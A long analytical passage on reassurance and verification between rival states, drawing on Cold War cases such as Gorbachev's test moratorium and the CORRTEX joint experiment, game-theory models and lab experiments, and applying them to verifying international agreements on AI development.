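The Americans had also misjudged Soviet capabilities. They had believed about 10,000 Soviet troops were on the island, when there were more than 40,000. In Havana in 1992, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, revealed that those troops had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. The Americans planning an invasion had not known that the warheads were there.

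Some of the false beliefs had been created on purpose. Kennedy had secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, and for years most Americans thought Khrushchev had backed down only because Kennedy stood firm. At the Moscow conference Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis to hide how explicit the bargain had been.

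The conferences are strong evidence that each side had been wrong about the other, because participants often said things that embarrassed their own governments, and documents confirmed much of what they said. But their memories were not always reliable. Gribkov said that the Soviet commander in Cuba had authority to use the short-range weapons if the Americans landed. Documents released later showed that Moscow had drafted an order giving him that authority but never signed it, and that during the crisis it forbade him to use the weapons without permission.

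## Why does an exchange need reciprocity?

At the Moscow conference in 1989, McNamara told the Cubans that the Kennedy administration had not intended to invade. The same statement would have been weak evidence in 1962, because an administration planning an invasion would also have made it. Rivals who are still armed against each other need stronger evidence. Both sides need it because, in the stag-hunt game, a state that has been reassured will still race if it expects a rival that has not been reassured to race.

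### Reasons to mislead

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rivals cannot avoid war simply by telling each other the truth, because each knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and may gain by lying about them.

Whether a state exaggerates its resolve or its friendliness depends on what it wants from its rival. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, distinguishes two situations. A state bargaining over disputed territory wants to seem more determined than it is, because a rival that expects a fight will concede more. A state that wants to stop its rival from arming against it tries to seem friendlier than it is. Governments can be in both situations at once. For example, the United States bargains with China over Taiwan while unsure whether China will uphold or challenge the wider international order.

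Yoder thinks it is harder to show friendliness than determination. A state that is willing to fight can often show it without harming itself, for example by making a threat that it would carry out anyway. But a peaceful state that disarms to prove its good intentions will suffer if it has misjudged its rival. It may therefore hesitate, which lets a hostile state hesitate too without revealing its hostility. Concessions can also be ambiguous, because a government that gives up a weapon may want peace or may never have cared much about that weapon.

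### What makes a concession believable

The strength of a costly signal as evidence depends on how much more likely a peaceful state is to send it than a hostile one. Imagine 200 rivals, half of them peaceful and half hostile. If all 200 would declare that they want peace, a declaration leaves the chance that a given rival is peaceful at 50 per cent. But if 90 of the peaceful states and 30 of the hostile ones would make a certain concession, 90 of the 120 states that make it are peaceful. A state that sees its rival make this concession should raise its estimate from 50 to 75 per cent, which is above the two-thirds threshold for restraint in the stag-hunt game. A refusal should lower the estimate to 12.5 per cent, because only 10 peaceful states would refuse, compared with 70 hostile ones.

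A state learns nothing about its rival by making a concession itself. If B concedes and A does not, A's estimate of the chance that B will show restraint rises to 75 per cent, while B's estimate for A stays at 50 or falls, so B races. Once both have conceded, each can expect 3 from restraint and 2.75 from racing.

These percentages are invented, and the concession works only because hostile states are less willing to make it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd's model has two rounds, and the stakes in the first can be smaller or larger than in the second (Yoder and Haynes 2020, *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*). Both sides move, see what the other did, revise their beliefs and move again.

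The stag-hunt payoffs can illustrate this. In this example, a hostile state gets 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint, the reverse of a peaceful state's payoffs. Each side thinks the chance that the other is peaceful is only one in three, which is too low to justify restraint in a single round. Each also treats restraint in the first round as proof that the other is peaceful, and racing as proof that it is hostile. The table shows a state's average total payoff over both rounds for each first-round choice.

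| First-round stakes, compared with the second | Peaceful state restrains | Peaceful state races | Hostile state restrains | Hostile state races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 2.93 | 2.47 | 2.87 | 2.53 |
| One half | 3.33 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.33 |
| Equal | 4.00 | 4.33 | 3.67 | 4.67 |

If the first step is very small, a hostile state does better by restraining itself, because it gives up little now and can exploit a trusting rival later. Restraint therefore doesn't show that a state is peaceful. If the first step is as large as the second, even a peaceful state races, because it is too likely to be exploited. If the first step is half as large as the second, peaceful states restrain themselves and hostile ones race, so each side learns whether the other is peaceful or hostile.

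Kydd concluded that a suitable first step exists however little the two sides trust each other, although the step must be smaller when trust is lower. This conclusion depends on how much a hostile state can gain from deception. If a hostile state valued racing alone at 5 and mutual restraint at 4, no single first step would distinguish hostile from peaceful states once trust fell below about 29 per cent.

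### A laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. A computer paired the players at random and gave each one peaceful or hostile payoffs. Players knew their own payoffs, but knew only the probability that their partner was peaceful, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to double them. Between the rounds, players guessed whether their partner was peaceful or hostile and earned 50 cents if they were right. The sessions produced 8,046 observations.

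The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 per cent of the players who restrained themselves in the first round were peaceful, compared with nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players also became more trusting after a costlier signal. Two peaceful players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

However, peaceful pairs cooperated much less than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, it predicts that every peaceful pair will cooperate in the second round. With all levels of trust combined, the highest cooperation rate at any stakes was just over 40 per cent. When players had a two-thirds chance of meeting a peaceful partner, the rate peaked at 54 per cent. When they had a one-third chance, peaceful pairs cooperated only 20 to 40 per cent of the time, even at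 intermediate stakes. Kydd had thought that initial trust would not matter in this way.

Much of the shortfall came from excessive caution. Where restraint was the better choice in the first round, peaceful players still raced 43 per cent of the time. In one high-trust condition, restraint would have earned them an average of 91 cents and racing only 65. The cautious players who raced also judged their partners less accurately, guessing their type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for players who restrained themselves.

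Officials may reason better than students about strategy, or may be more cautious because they have far more to lose than a dollar. The players also could not talk to each other. In a real exchange, each side could say which concession it would find convincing, which might raise the rate of cooperation, though Yoder and Haynes did not test this.

### Osgood's plan

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed building trust through small steps in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called his method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT, and thought of it as an arms race run backwards. One state announces a modest concession and invites its rival to reciprocate. It makes the concession on schedule whether or not the rival responds, and then makes others of different kinds. It takes larger risks only if the rival reciprocates, and it always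 keeps enough force to defend itself.

Persistence distinguishes GRIT from simply copying the rival's last move. A distrustful government is likely to dismiss the first concession, and a state that gave up at that point would confirm its suspicions. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* likewise holds that distrust leads policy-makers to dismiss cooperative signals, and it recommends either unilateral concessions or a series of small agreements that test the other side's good faith. The weakness of GRIT is that a hostile state can take the early steps without giving up much, so they become convincing only as they add up.

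Laboratory games have tested parts of the idea. In *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, including Rapoport, had 64 pairs of male students play a disarmament game 55 times. Each player chose how many of his 20 tokens to turn over. The researchers told half the pairs that this converted missiles into factories. If both players turned over all their tokens, each earned 20 units. A player who turned over all his tokens while his partner turned over none lost 20 units, and the partner gained 40.

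By the end, 26 pairs were cooperating almost fully, 17 were hardly cooperating, and 21 were in between. Average scores on five measures of personality and attitudes did not predict which group a pair would end up in. One active supporter of disarmament kept rearming at his partner's expense, and said afterwards that he had seen too good an opportunity to make a killing. Nobody in this experiment was following Osgood's plan, but the results suggest that good intentions are a poor guide to how two people will treat each other in an arms race.

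*Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) tested GRIT directly. Ninety-six people played against a simulated partner who at first cooperated half the time. The partner then either kept doing so or announced a conciliatory strategy and followed it, with occasional retaliation. In the last part of the game, the partner always cooperated. Lindskold's experiments from this period generally found that people cooperated more with a partner who announced conciliatory moves and kept to them. But a simulated partner has no voters or generals to satisfy, so these games show how people respond to GRIT, not whether a government could sustain it.

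### Did GRIT work for Gorbachev?

In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August until the new year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He renewed the moratorium several times and kept to it for 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, give several reasons why the Americans did not reciprocate Gorbachev's testing moratorium. Officials remembered that Khrushchev had begun a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. Some suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct Reagan's planned missile defences. Gorbachev had also announced the moratorium on television only a day after writing to Reagan about it, which made it look like propaganda. Washington did something similar just before Gorbachev's announcement,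 when it publicised an invitation to Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada. The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

The moratorium was also a weak signal, because a hostile government might well have made the same offer. Gorbachev could end it at any time, and some American officials believed the Soviet Union had rushed through an unusual number of tests beforehand. Still, the moratorium helped revive discussion of limits on testing. In 1988 the two countries held a joint experiment in measuring nuclear tests, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties they had signed in the 1970s.

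Reciprocity came much faster in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced large changes to American nuclear forces and challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps. Gorbachev responded eight days later. Bush announced further measures in January 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, answered the next day. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. But the Cold War was almost over when Bush made his first announcement. The episode shows that unilateral steps can work quickly between governments that have begun to trust each other, but creating that trust is harder.

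Scholars disagree about how much GRIT, Osgood's strategy, explains the end of the Cold War. Collins (1998), in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War*, interpreted the end of the conflict through it. Ralph (1999), in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War*, agreed that GRIT had helped end the military conflict, but thought the Cold War was about more than the military balance. He argued that Washington was waiting to see whether Gorbachev could carry out his plans and make the Soviet Union more liberal. Richard Bitzinger, in RAND's *Gorbachev and GRIT*, questioned whether the strategy had succeeded at all.

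Collins (1999), in *Reply*, conceded that Gorbachev may have used GRIT without knowing it. He also thought that the Reagan administration had accepted Soviet concessions without reciprocating and credited them to its own toughness. This is a serious risk for any state that moves first, because a rival that believes pressure produced the last concession has a reason to apply more.

The best statistical test gives GRIT little support. In *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff scored Soviet conduct towards the United States in each of the 504 months from 1948 to 1989, subtracting hostile acts from cooperative ones. The score rose abruptly when Gorbachev took power and stayed higher, but the rise was only about 35 points on a scale that had ranged over several hundred. His initiatives had no significant additional effect in the months he announced them.

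This counts against the idea that a deliberate plan of concessions drove Soviet policy. It is much weaker evidence about whether GRIT works, because Schneider and colleagues measured Soviet conduct, while GRIT is meant to change the rival's conduct. They also found little support for the alternative explanation that Reagan's firmness forced the Soviet Union to change. American policy had already become more hostile under President Carter, and they could not show that this hostility caused Soviet cooperation.

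### When a rival misreads a concession

GRIT assumes that the rival notices each concession. Acemoglu and Wolitzky examined what happens when it sometimes does not, using a repeated game in which the two sides take turns moving first. Suppose the game has the stag-hunt payoffs, each side initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is hostile, and each mistakes restraint for racing one time in ten. A state that moves first will then restrain itself as long as it puts the chance that its rival is hostile below about 44 per cent.

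A restrains itself in the first round, but B believes A raced. B's suspicion jumps from 30 to 81 per cent, so B races when its turn comes. A can explain this in three ways: B is hostile, B misread A's move, or A has just misread B's. A's suspicion rises to 69 per cent, so A races as well. From then on, each sees the other race, as it expected, and neither tries restraint again.

If A had known about B's mistake, it could have continued to restrain itself until B saw its move correctly. Regular role-reversal meetings could reveal such mistakes. Osgood's rule of continuing even when the rival doesn't respond would also help, because it gives the rival more chances to see the restraint. The governments in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model never do this, because they consider only the current round.

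Forgetting can end a conflict too. If each side knows only the rival's most recent opening move, it cannot tell how the conflict began. The longer the two have dealt with each other, the more chances an accident has had to start a conflict, so the conflict is weaker evidence about the rival. Eventually one side tries restraint again. With the numbers above, this happens every eight rounds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this pattern to the repeated civil wars between Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives, which began in 1851 and alternated with periods of peace.

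Better observation does not necessarily shorten these conflicts. If the two sides misread restraint only one time in a hundred, they start afresh every 58 rounds instead of every eight. They make fewer mistakes, but each side is more convinced by what it thinks it saw.

### Unequal rivals

An exchange can affect the two sides differently if one is more powerful. In *The Power of Being Heard*, Emile Bruneau and Rebecca Saxe (2012) paired Mexican immigrants with white Americans in Arizona, and Palestinians with Israelis. One person in each pair wrote about the difficulties of life in their society, and the other summarised what the first had written. Mexican immigrants' and Palestinians' attitudes towards the other group improved more when they wrote, while white Americans' and Israelis' attitudes improved more when they summarised.

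Palestinians who wrote about the same subject without an Israeli partner did not change their attitudes, so it seems to matter that someone on the other side is listening. Bruneau and Saxe suggested that differences in power might explain their results. They measured attitudes, so the study does not show who understood the other side better, but it does suggest that if only one side explains itself at a meeting, it should be the weaker side, with the stronger side listening. Role reversal avoids this problem by having each side both explain and listen.

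The participants in that study risked little by describing their lives, but a state that is behind in an arms race risks much more by disclosing what it has. If A has four large data centres and B has one, A learns from B's honest answer how little it has to fear. If the two then agree to build no more, B stays behind. Reagan made this objection to the test moratorium, saying that the Soviet Union had finished its tests and that if the United States stopped as well it would "not be able to catch up". The United States was then modernising its nuclear forces, while the Soviet programme had slowed.

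Bidgood and Revill therefore recommend taking unilateral steps when both sides are at similar stages of modernisation. They add that the steps can differ, since each state can choose measures that suit its own forces. In the data-centre example, A could promise not to expand for two years while B catches up part of the way, and B could disclose what it uses its one centre for. But the two would have to agree on what trade is fair, and each has an incentive to overstate the value of what it offers.

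Yoder argues that a rising state's concessions are less credible because even a hostile state would cooperate while it was weak and press its demands once it was stronger. A rival may therefore reasonably doubt that the rising state's restraint will last.

This is one reason for the stronger side to go first, and Freeman (2025) says in *Toward a 'Reassurance Spiral' in US–China Relations* that it typically does. Freeman recommends that both countries begin with steps that carry little political risk. For the United States, these include restating its commitment to a peaceful resolution over Taiwan and making its surveillance flights more predictable. Leaders are more likely to take such steps, but many of them require little more than a statement, which a hostile government could also make. In Kydd's model, they would therefore not reassure anyone by themselves, though they may be a sensible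 way to start a sequence of concessions.

### Can a state ever know enough?

Offensive realists, such as John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, doubt that any sequence of concessions can do this. They argue that a state can virtually never be confident of another's intentions and must assume the worst because its survival may be at stake. They also think useful signals hardly ever exist, because a frightened state will not make a risky concession even if it is peaceful, and a hostile state will also make any concession that is safe enough for a frightened one.

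Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, takes a less extreme position. States can show that they are peaceful, but doing so often makes them more vulnerable. They can avoid this added vulnerability only if defensive weapons are distinguishable from offensive ones and neither kind has the advantage. If defence has the advantage, hostile states will also buy defensive weapons, so a peaceful state must make large concessions to stand out.

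Kydd answers that a peaceful state can choose the size of its first step and does not need to be certain. Assuming the worst can also leave both sides worse off, because two peaceful states that race each get 2 when they could have had 4. Yoder and Haynes go further and call offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational states, since a rational state would not ignore informative signals. But they think it may describe how some leaders behave. Many of their players were too pessimistic, while others in the same position took the risk, so the situation alone did not force anyone to assume the worst.

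The objection is stronger when exploitation would be disastrous. If a state must be 80 per cent sure of its rival, as in the earlier example of a lasting lead in AI, the concession that raised its estimate from 50 to 75 per cent is no longer enough. A second concession with the same odds would raise it to 90 per cent, but only if a hostile state that made the first concession is no more likely than other hostile states to make the second. A government that has decided to deceive its rival will probably make both. This is a good reason to follow Osgood's advice to vary the concessions, so that a deceiver would have to give up several different things.

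A state cannot learn from any of this what its rival will want in ten years. According to Ralph, some American officials doubted whether Gorbachev could carry out his plans, whatever they thought of his aims, and a successor might have reversed his policies. In that case, the most useful concessions are those a later government cannot quickly undo. Khrushchev ended his moratorium abruptly, but a government that has destroyed its weapons needs time to rebuild them, which gives its rival time to respond.

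## What has to be verified, and what can be verified about AI?

A government can use that time only if it notices that its rival is rebuilding. To notice, it needs verification, meaning checks on a rival's statements or compliance that do not rely on the rival's word. These checks work much better for some kinds of statement than for others.

### Which claims can a rival check?

In the data-centre example, A's delegate told B why A had kept quiet about the centre, who owned it and what the machines were for. B would need different evidence to check each claim. The table lists claims that AI rivals are likely to make, starting with the hardest to check.

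| Claim | Example | What a check could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Motives | "We kept the centre secret because we feared export controls." | Whether documents and past conduct fit the stated motive |
| Planned uses | "We will not use these machines for cyber attacks." | Nothing at first, though later conduct may contradict the promise |
| Existing models | "Our model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon." | How one copy of the model performs in tests |
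| Training runs | "We have trained nothing above the agreed size." | Whether the records, the machines and the power use agree |
| Chips and data centres | "We have four large data centres." | Where the buildings are and, with access, how many chips they hold |

Inspectors can't observe motives, although a rival can make its stated motives more believable by doing something it would be unlikely to do if it were insincere. A government that keeps a promise about future use, such as the American and Chinese leaders' commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, can still break it later. Models are files, so a developer can show inspectors one model and use another. Large collections of chips are easier to check because they fill buildings and draw a lot of power.

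*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checks on declared activity and checks for undeclared activity. For declared activity, inspectors must confirm that a developer produced a model in the way it described, and that the model has the properties the rules require. They must also confirm that nobody used a known data centre for undeclared activity, and that no data centre is hidden. Checking declared activity is worth little without these further checks, because a cheater would declare only its permitted work.

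Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. They also warn that a state can obey a technical rule without removing the danger it was meant to address. For example, inspectors might prove that a model was trained with less computation than the agreed limit, but the model might still be dangerous.

### Enough to prove compliance, but not enough to help an attacker

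States rarely agree to limit their arms, even though the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. States refuse to do this because inspectors would also learn other things, such as how few shells are in a depot or how to attack a base.

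A simplified version of their model shows when this prevents an agreement. Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth 10 to B, and that secretly acquiring the banned weapon is worth 30. In each period B can give up 1 to make a secret attempt, which has a 20 per cent chance of success. Success gains B an extra 20, so an attempt gains 4 on average, or 3 after subtracting the 1 B gave up. If the attempt fails and A detects it, A ends the agreement and B loses 10. Since 80 per cent of attempts fail, B would lose 8 on average if A detected every failure. B therefore stops gaining from cheating once A can detect about 38 per cent of failed attempts (3 ÷ 8). If the weapon is quicker to build, so that an attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time, A must detect about 71 per cent (5 ÷ 7).

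Now suppose that any inspection good enough to detect more than half the attempts to cheat would also show A where B keeps its other weapons. A would then do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement, so B can't safely accept such an inspection. The two can still agree to ban the slower weapon, with a detection rate between 38 and 50 per cent, but no level of inspection for the faster one would satisfy both. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two could always agree, however tempted B was to cheat, because B could accept more inspections.

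In one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Yet it had obstructed inspectors for years. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so questioning its staff would have revealed how to reach him. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

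That was a misperception of intentions, and a role-reversal exchange might have exposed it. But the exchange could not have made the inspections safe for Saddam, because Washington did want to remove him.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections, because spies could easily count ships that took years to build in the open. They did not limit aircraft. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". A data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship, but its owner can switch it to military work even faster than an aircraft factory could switch to bombers.

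A narrower check can ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. In negotiations with the Soviet Union over intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty became possible after American negotiators proposed a sensor at one missile plant that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a neutral inspector, though Iraq's experience shows why a state might doubt that an inspector will stay neutral.

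They judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said and wrote. Officials who disliked an agreement for other reasons could have complained about spying, so this evidence may make the trade-off look more important than it was. In a later book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic politics, arguing that a change of leader or social unrest can create the uncertainty that makes an agreement possible.

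### Measuring nuclear tests together

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. American analysts estimated the yield of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that these estimates created a misperception that lasted for years.

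The rock beneath the Nevada test site is hot and weakens seismic waves, while the rock beneath the main Soviet site does not. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger than an American one of the same size. The Americans had known about this kind of error since 1965, when an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska looked like 300 kilotons. In 1977 a scientific panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. As a result, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations between 1981 and 1990, although several reviews found no technical basis for the charge.

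The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests at the test site, using a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom, and engineers use electrical pulses to measure how quickly it shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so the cable shortens faster.

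Hydrodynamic monitoring of underground nuclear tests brought foreigners very close to a secret weapon. According to *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988), they would have to be at the site for about ten weeks and examine the outside of the container that held the bomb. The monitoring cable and electronics could also pick up the bomb's electromagnetic pulse, which contains information about its design. American engineers therefore designed the recorders not to measure the sensitive part of the signal, and the United States could insist on the same design for Soviet equipment.

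In 1988 the two governments tried the methods together, with one explosion at each side's test site. Twenty experts from each country visited the other's site in January, and they worked under a 105-page agreement. The Soviet side lacked the equipment to drill a straight enough hole, so it let the Americans fly in their own rig. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reports that American participants often cited this as an example of how well the teams cooperated.

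The first test, in Nevada on 17 August, produced a false alarm. The Americans expected about 140 kilotons, but their two cables gave figures slightly above 150 and slightly above 160, which suggested that the United States had broken the treaty. Lamb calculates that if this method, which Washington preferred, had been as accurate as the State Department claimed, the chance of two readings that high was about one in 300. The Soviet seismic stations, which American officials had called unreliable, gave 140. After the second test, in September, the White House still declared its method effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988).

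Neither government treated the Nevada reading as a violation. They had planned the test together and had a second measurement to compare it with. An American analyst who got the same figures from a Soviet test, with no Soviet colleague to ask, might well have reported another likely violation.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making it possible to ratify the treaty in 1990, and quotes the leader of the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, who thought that meeting American nuclear physicists had mattered more than the measurements. But Van der Vink and Paine argue that seismic stations inside the Soviet Union could have been about as accurate as CORRTEX, and that some American officials liked CORRTEX because it diverted attention from a complete ban on testing. CORRTEX could never verify such a ban because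 it requires a hole drilled beside the test, which inspectors can't arrange if a rival is hiding the test.

### How could states check AI development?

Inspectors who checked only declared training runs would face the same problem. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The table compares the first five with two older proposals, counting chips and sending inspectors. It leaves out spying, which states already do.

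| Method | What it would show | What it could miss | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | How much computing power a rival has, and where | What the chips are computing, and any hidden ones | Satellite images and public records help, but neither is enough alone |
| Re-running parts of a declared training run, and metering power | Whether the run happened as described and accounts for the centre's activity | Faked records, and work at other sites | Unsolved technical problems, and sensors still to make and install |
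| Reading traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Work at sites without the devices | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Security features in chips | What code a chip ran | Work on older chips, or on chips with a secret flaw | Basic versions are common, but not ones that rivals could trust |
| Inspectors | Whether chips are switched off and devices are intact | What a running chip is computing | Long used in arms control |
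| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything an insider knows | Secrets that a few loyal people keep | Usable now, with uncertain results |

Counting chips gives the other methods a starting point. Suppose a state has bought 100,000 advanced chips and inspectors find 95,000. The missing 5,000 may have broken or been sold, but they could also be in a hidden data centre, where they would be enough for the kind of large-scale work that Baker and colleagues want to monitor.

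To check a declared training run, inspectors would ask the developer to save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data. They would then pick some intervals at random and repeat the computation on a small set of machines that both sides trust. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, and repeating a false interval always exposed it, 60 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Researchers still need a reliable way to recognise code and data designed to fool the test.

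The inspectors also need to know that the declared runs are the only ones. If a centre has 10,000 chips and the power readings suggest that all of them were busy for 100 days, the centre did a million chip-days of work. If its declared runs add up to 920,000, then 80,000 chip-days are unaccounted for, equivalent to 800 chips working on something else the whole time. But inspectors cannot tell from power readings what that work was, and an inefficient program could explain part of the gap.

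Chips training a large model normally exchange far more data than chips running a finished one. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would use this difference by restricting the connections between chips, so that owners could run models but not train large ones. Where no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods would confirm that they stayed off. Switching the chips off makes them useless to their owner, but it eases the trade-off between transparency and security, because an inspector learns almost nothing from a machine that is off.

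Secure chips are the closest AI equivalent of the missile-plant sensor. A chip could log what it did and release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit. But a state that relies on a rival's supplier may worry that the supplier has built in a way to falsify the log or steal the model. States may also have to replace their older chips.

Methods that depend on people need no new technology, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects them to be critical if states want verification soon. Their success depends on how many people know the secret. If each insider independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting a hidden project, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent when 100 people know about it, but 18 per cent when only ten do. If AI systems took over more of the research, fewer people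 would know. Whistleblowers also need protection from the state whose secret they reveal.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspecting one reveals less about the other. In the data-centre example, the air base near A's new centre gives A a good reason to refuse inspectors, and B could easily mistake the refusal for a sign of guilt.

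Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but those answers still need research. In 2025 they expected that determined states could get around the technical layers of verification until researchers had made substantial progress. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track what goes into advanced AI and what the best systems can do. That suggests the US government lacks an adequate one.

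Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that states should try to verify limits on AI as a whole. In their chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, they call AI a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian systems are often identical and checking them would expose military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for instance through special hardware or watermarks. This would help states that want others to recognise their military systems, but a state could still hide a system by leaving it unmarked, so the cartel would also need a way to find unmarked systems.

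### What does an alarm mean?

No check is perfect, so a government has to decide how much to believe one. Suppose that 10 per cent of rivals hide a training run, and that a check catches 80 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest rivals. Out of 1,000 rivals:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiding a run** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Honest** | 90 | 810 | 900 |

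This check is much more useful for reassuring a government than for showing that its rival has cheated. If there is an alarm, the chance of cheating is 47 per cent (80 out of 170), so the rival is slightly more likely to be honest than not. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to 2.4 per cent (20 out of 830).

An alarm can still start a race, because it leaves only a 53 per cent chance that the rival is honest, which is below the two-thirds threshold in the stag-hunt game. A government that retaliated at once would punish an honest rival more often than a cheat, so it should investigate first. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of cheating rises to 88 per cent. If the second check finds nothing, it falls to about 16 per cent.

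The second check must not have the same source of error as the first. Measuring more Soviet tests with the formula from Nevada would have produced more false alarms, because every measurement contained the same error about the rock. Seismic and cable readings can be wrong for different reasons, as can power meters and whistleblowers, which is why Baker and colleagues want layers that work independently.

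The chance that an alarm means cheating also depends on what a government believed beforehand. If it thinks that 30 per cent of rivals cheat, the same alarm means a 77 per cent chance of cheating. Two governments can therefore see the same data and disagree in good faith about whether someone broke the rules, and better sensors may take a long time to resolve the disagreement. A role-reversal exchange would let each government find out what the other had assumed.

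### Can accurate knowledge make a race more dangerous?

Better knowledge of a rival's capabilities can also tempt developers to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed this with a model in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 minus their enmity, which ranges from 0 if they do not care who wins to 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

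Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and both know that one leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.3, which gives it almost a 30 per cent chance of success instead of nothing. The leader must therefore cut its safety until the other team has nothing to gain by cutting safety further. This happens at 0.2, where the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With a lead of 0.8, the chance would be only 20 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

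If each team knows only its own capability, it cannot tell how close the race is. Capable teams then choose more safety than weak ones. Since the more capable team always wins, the risk is high mainly when both teams are weak. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

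| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but developers can't forget what they know about their own work, so the last two columns are the relevant comparison for rivals deciding whether to share information. Sharing makes the race safer in the first row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners gives a large advantage, and more dangerous in the other rows.

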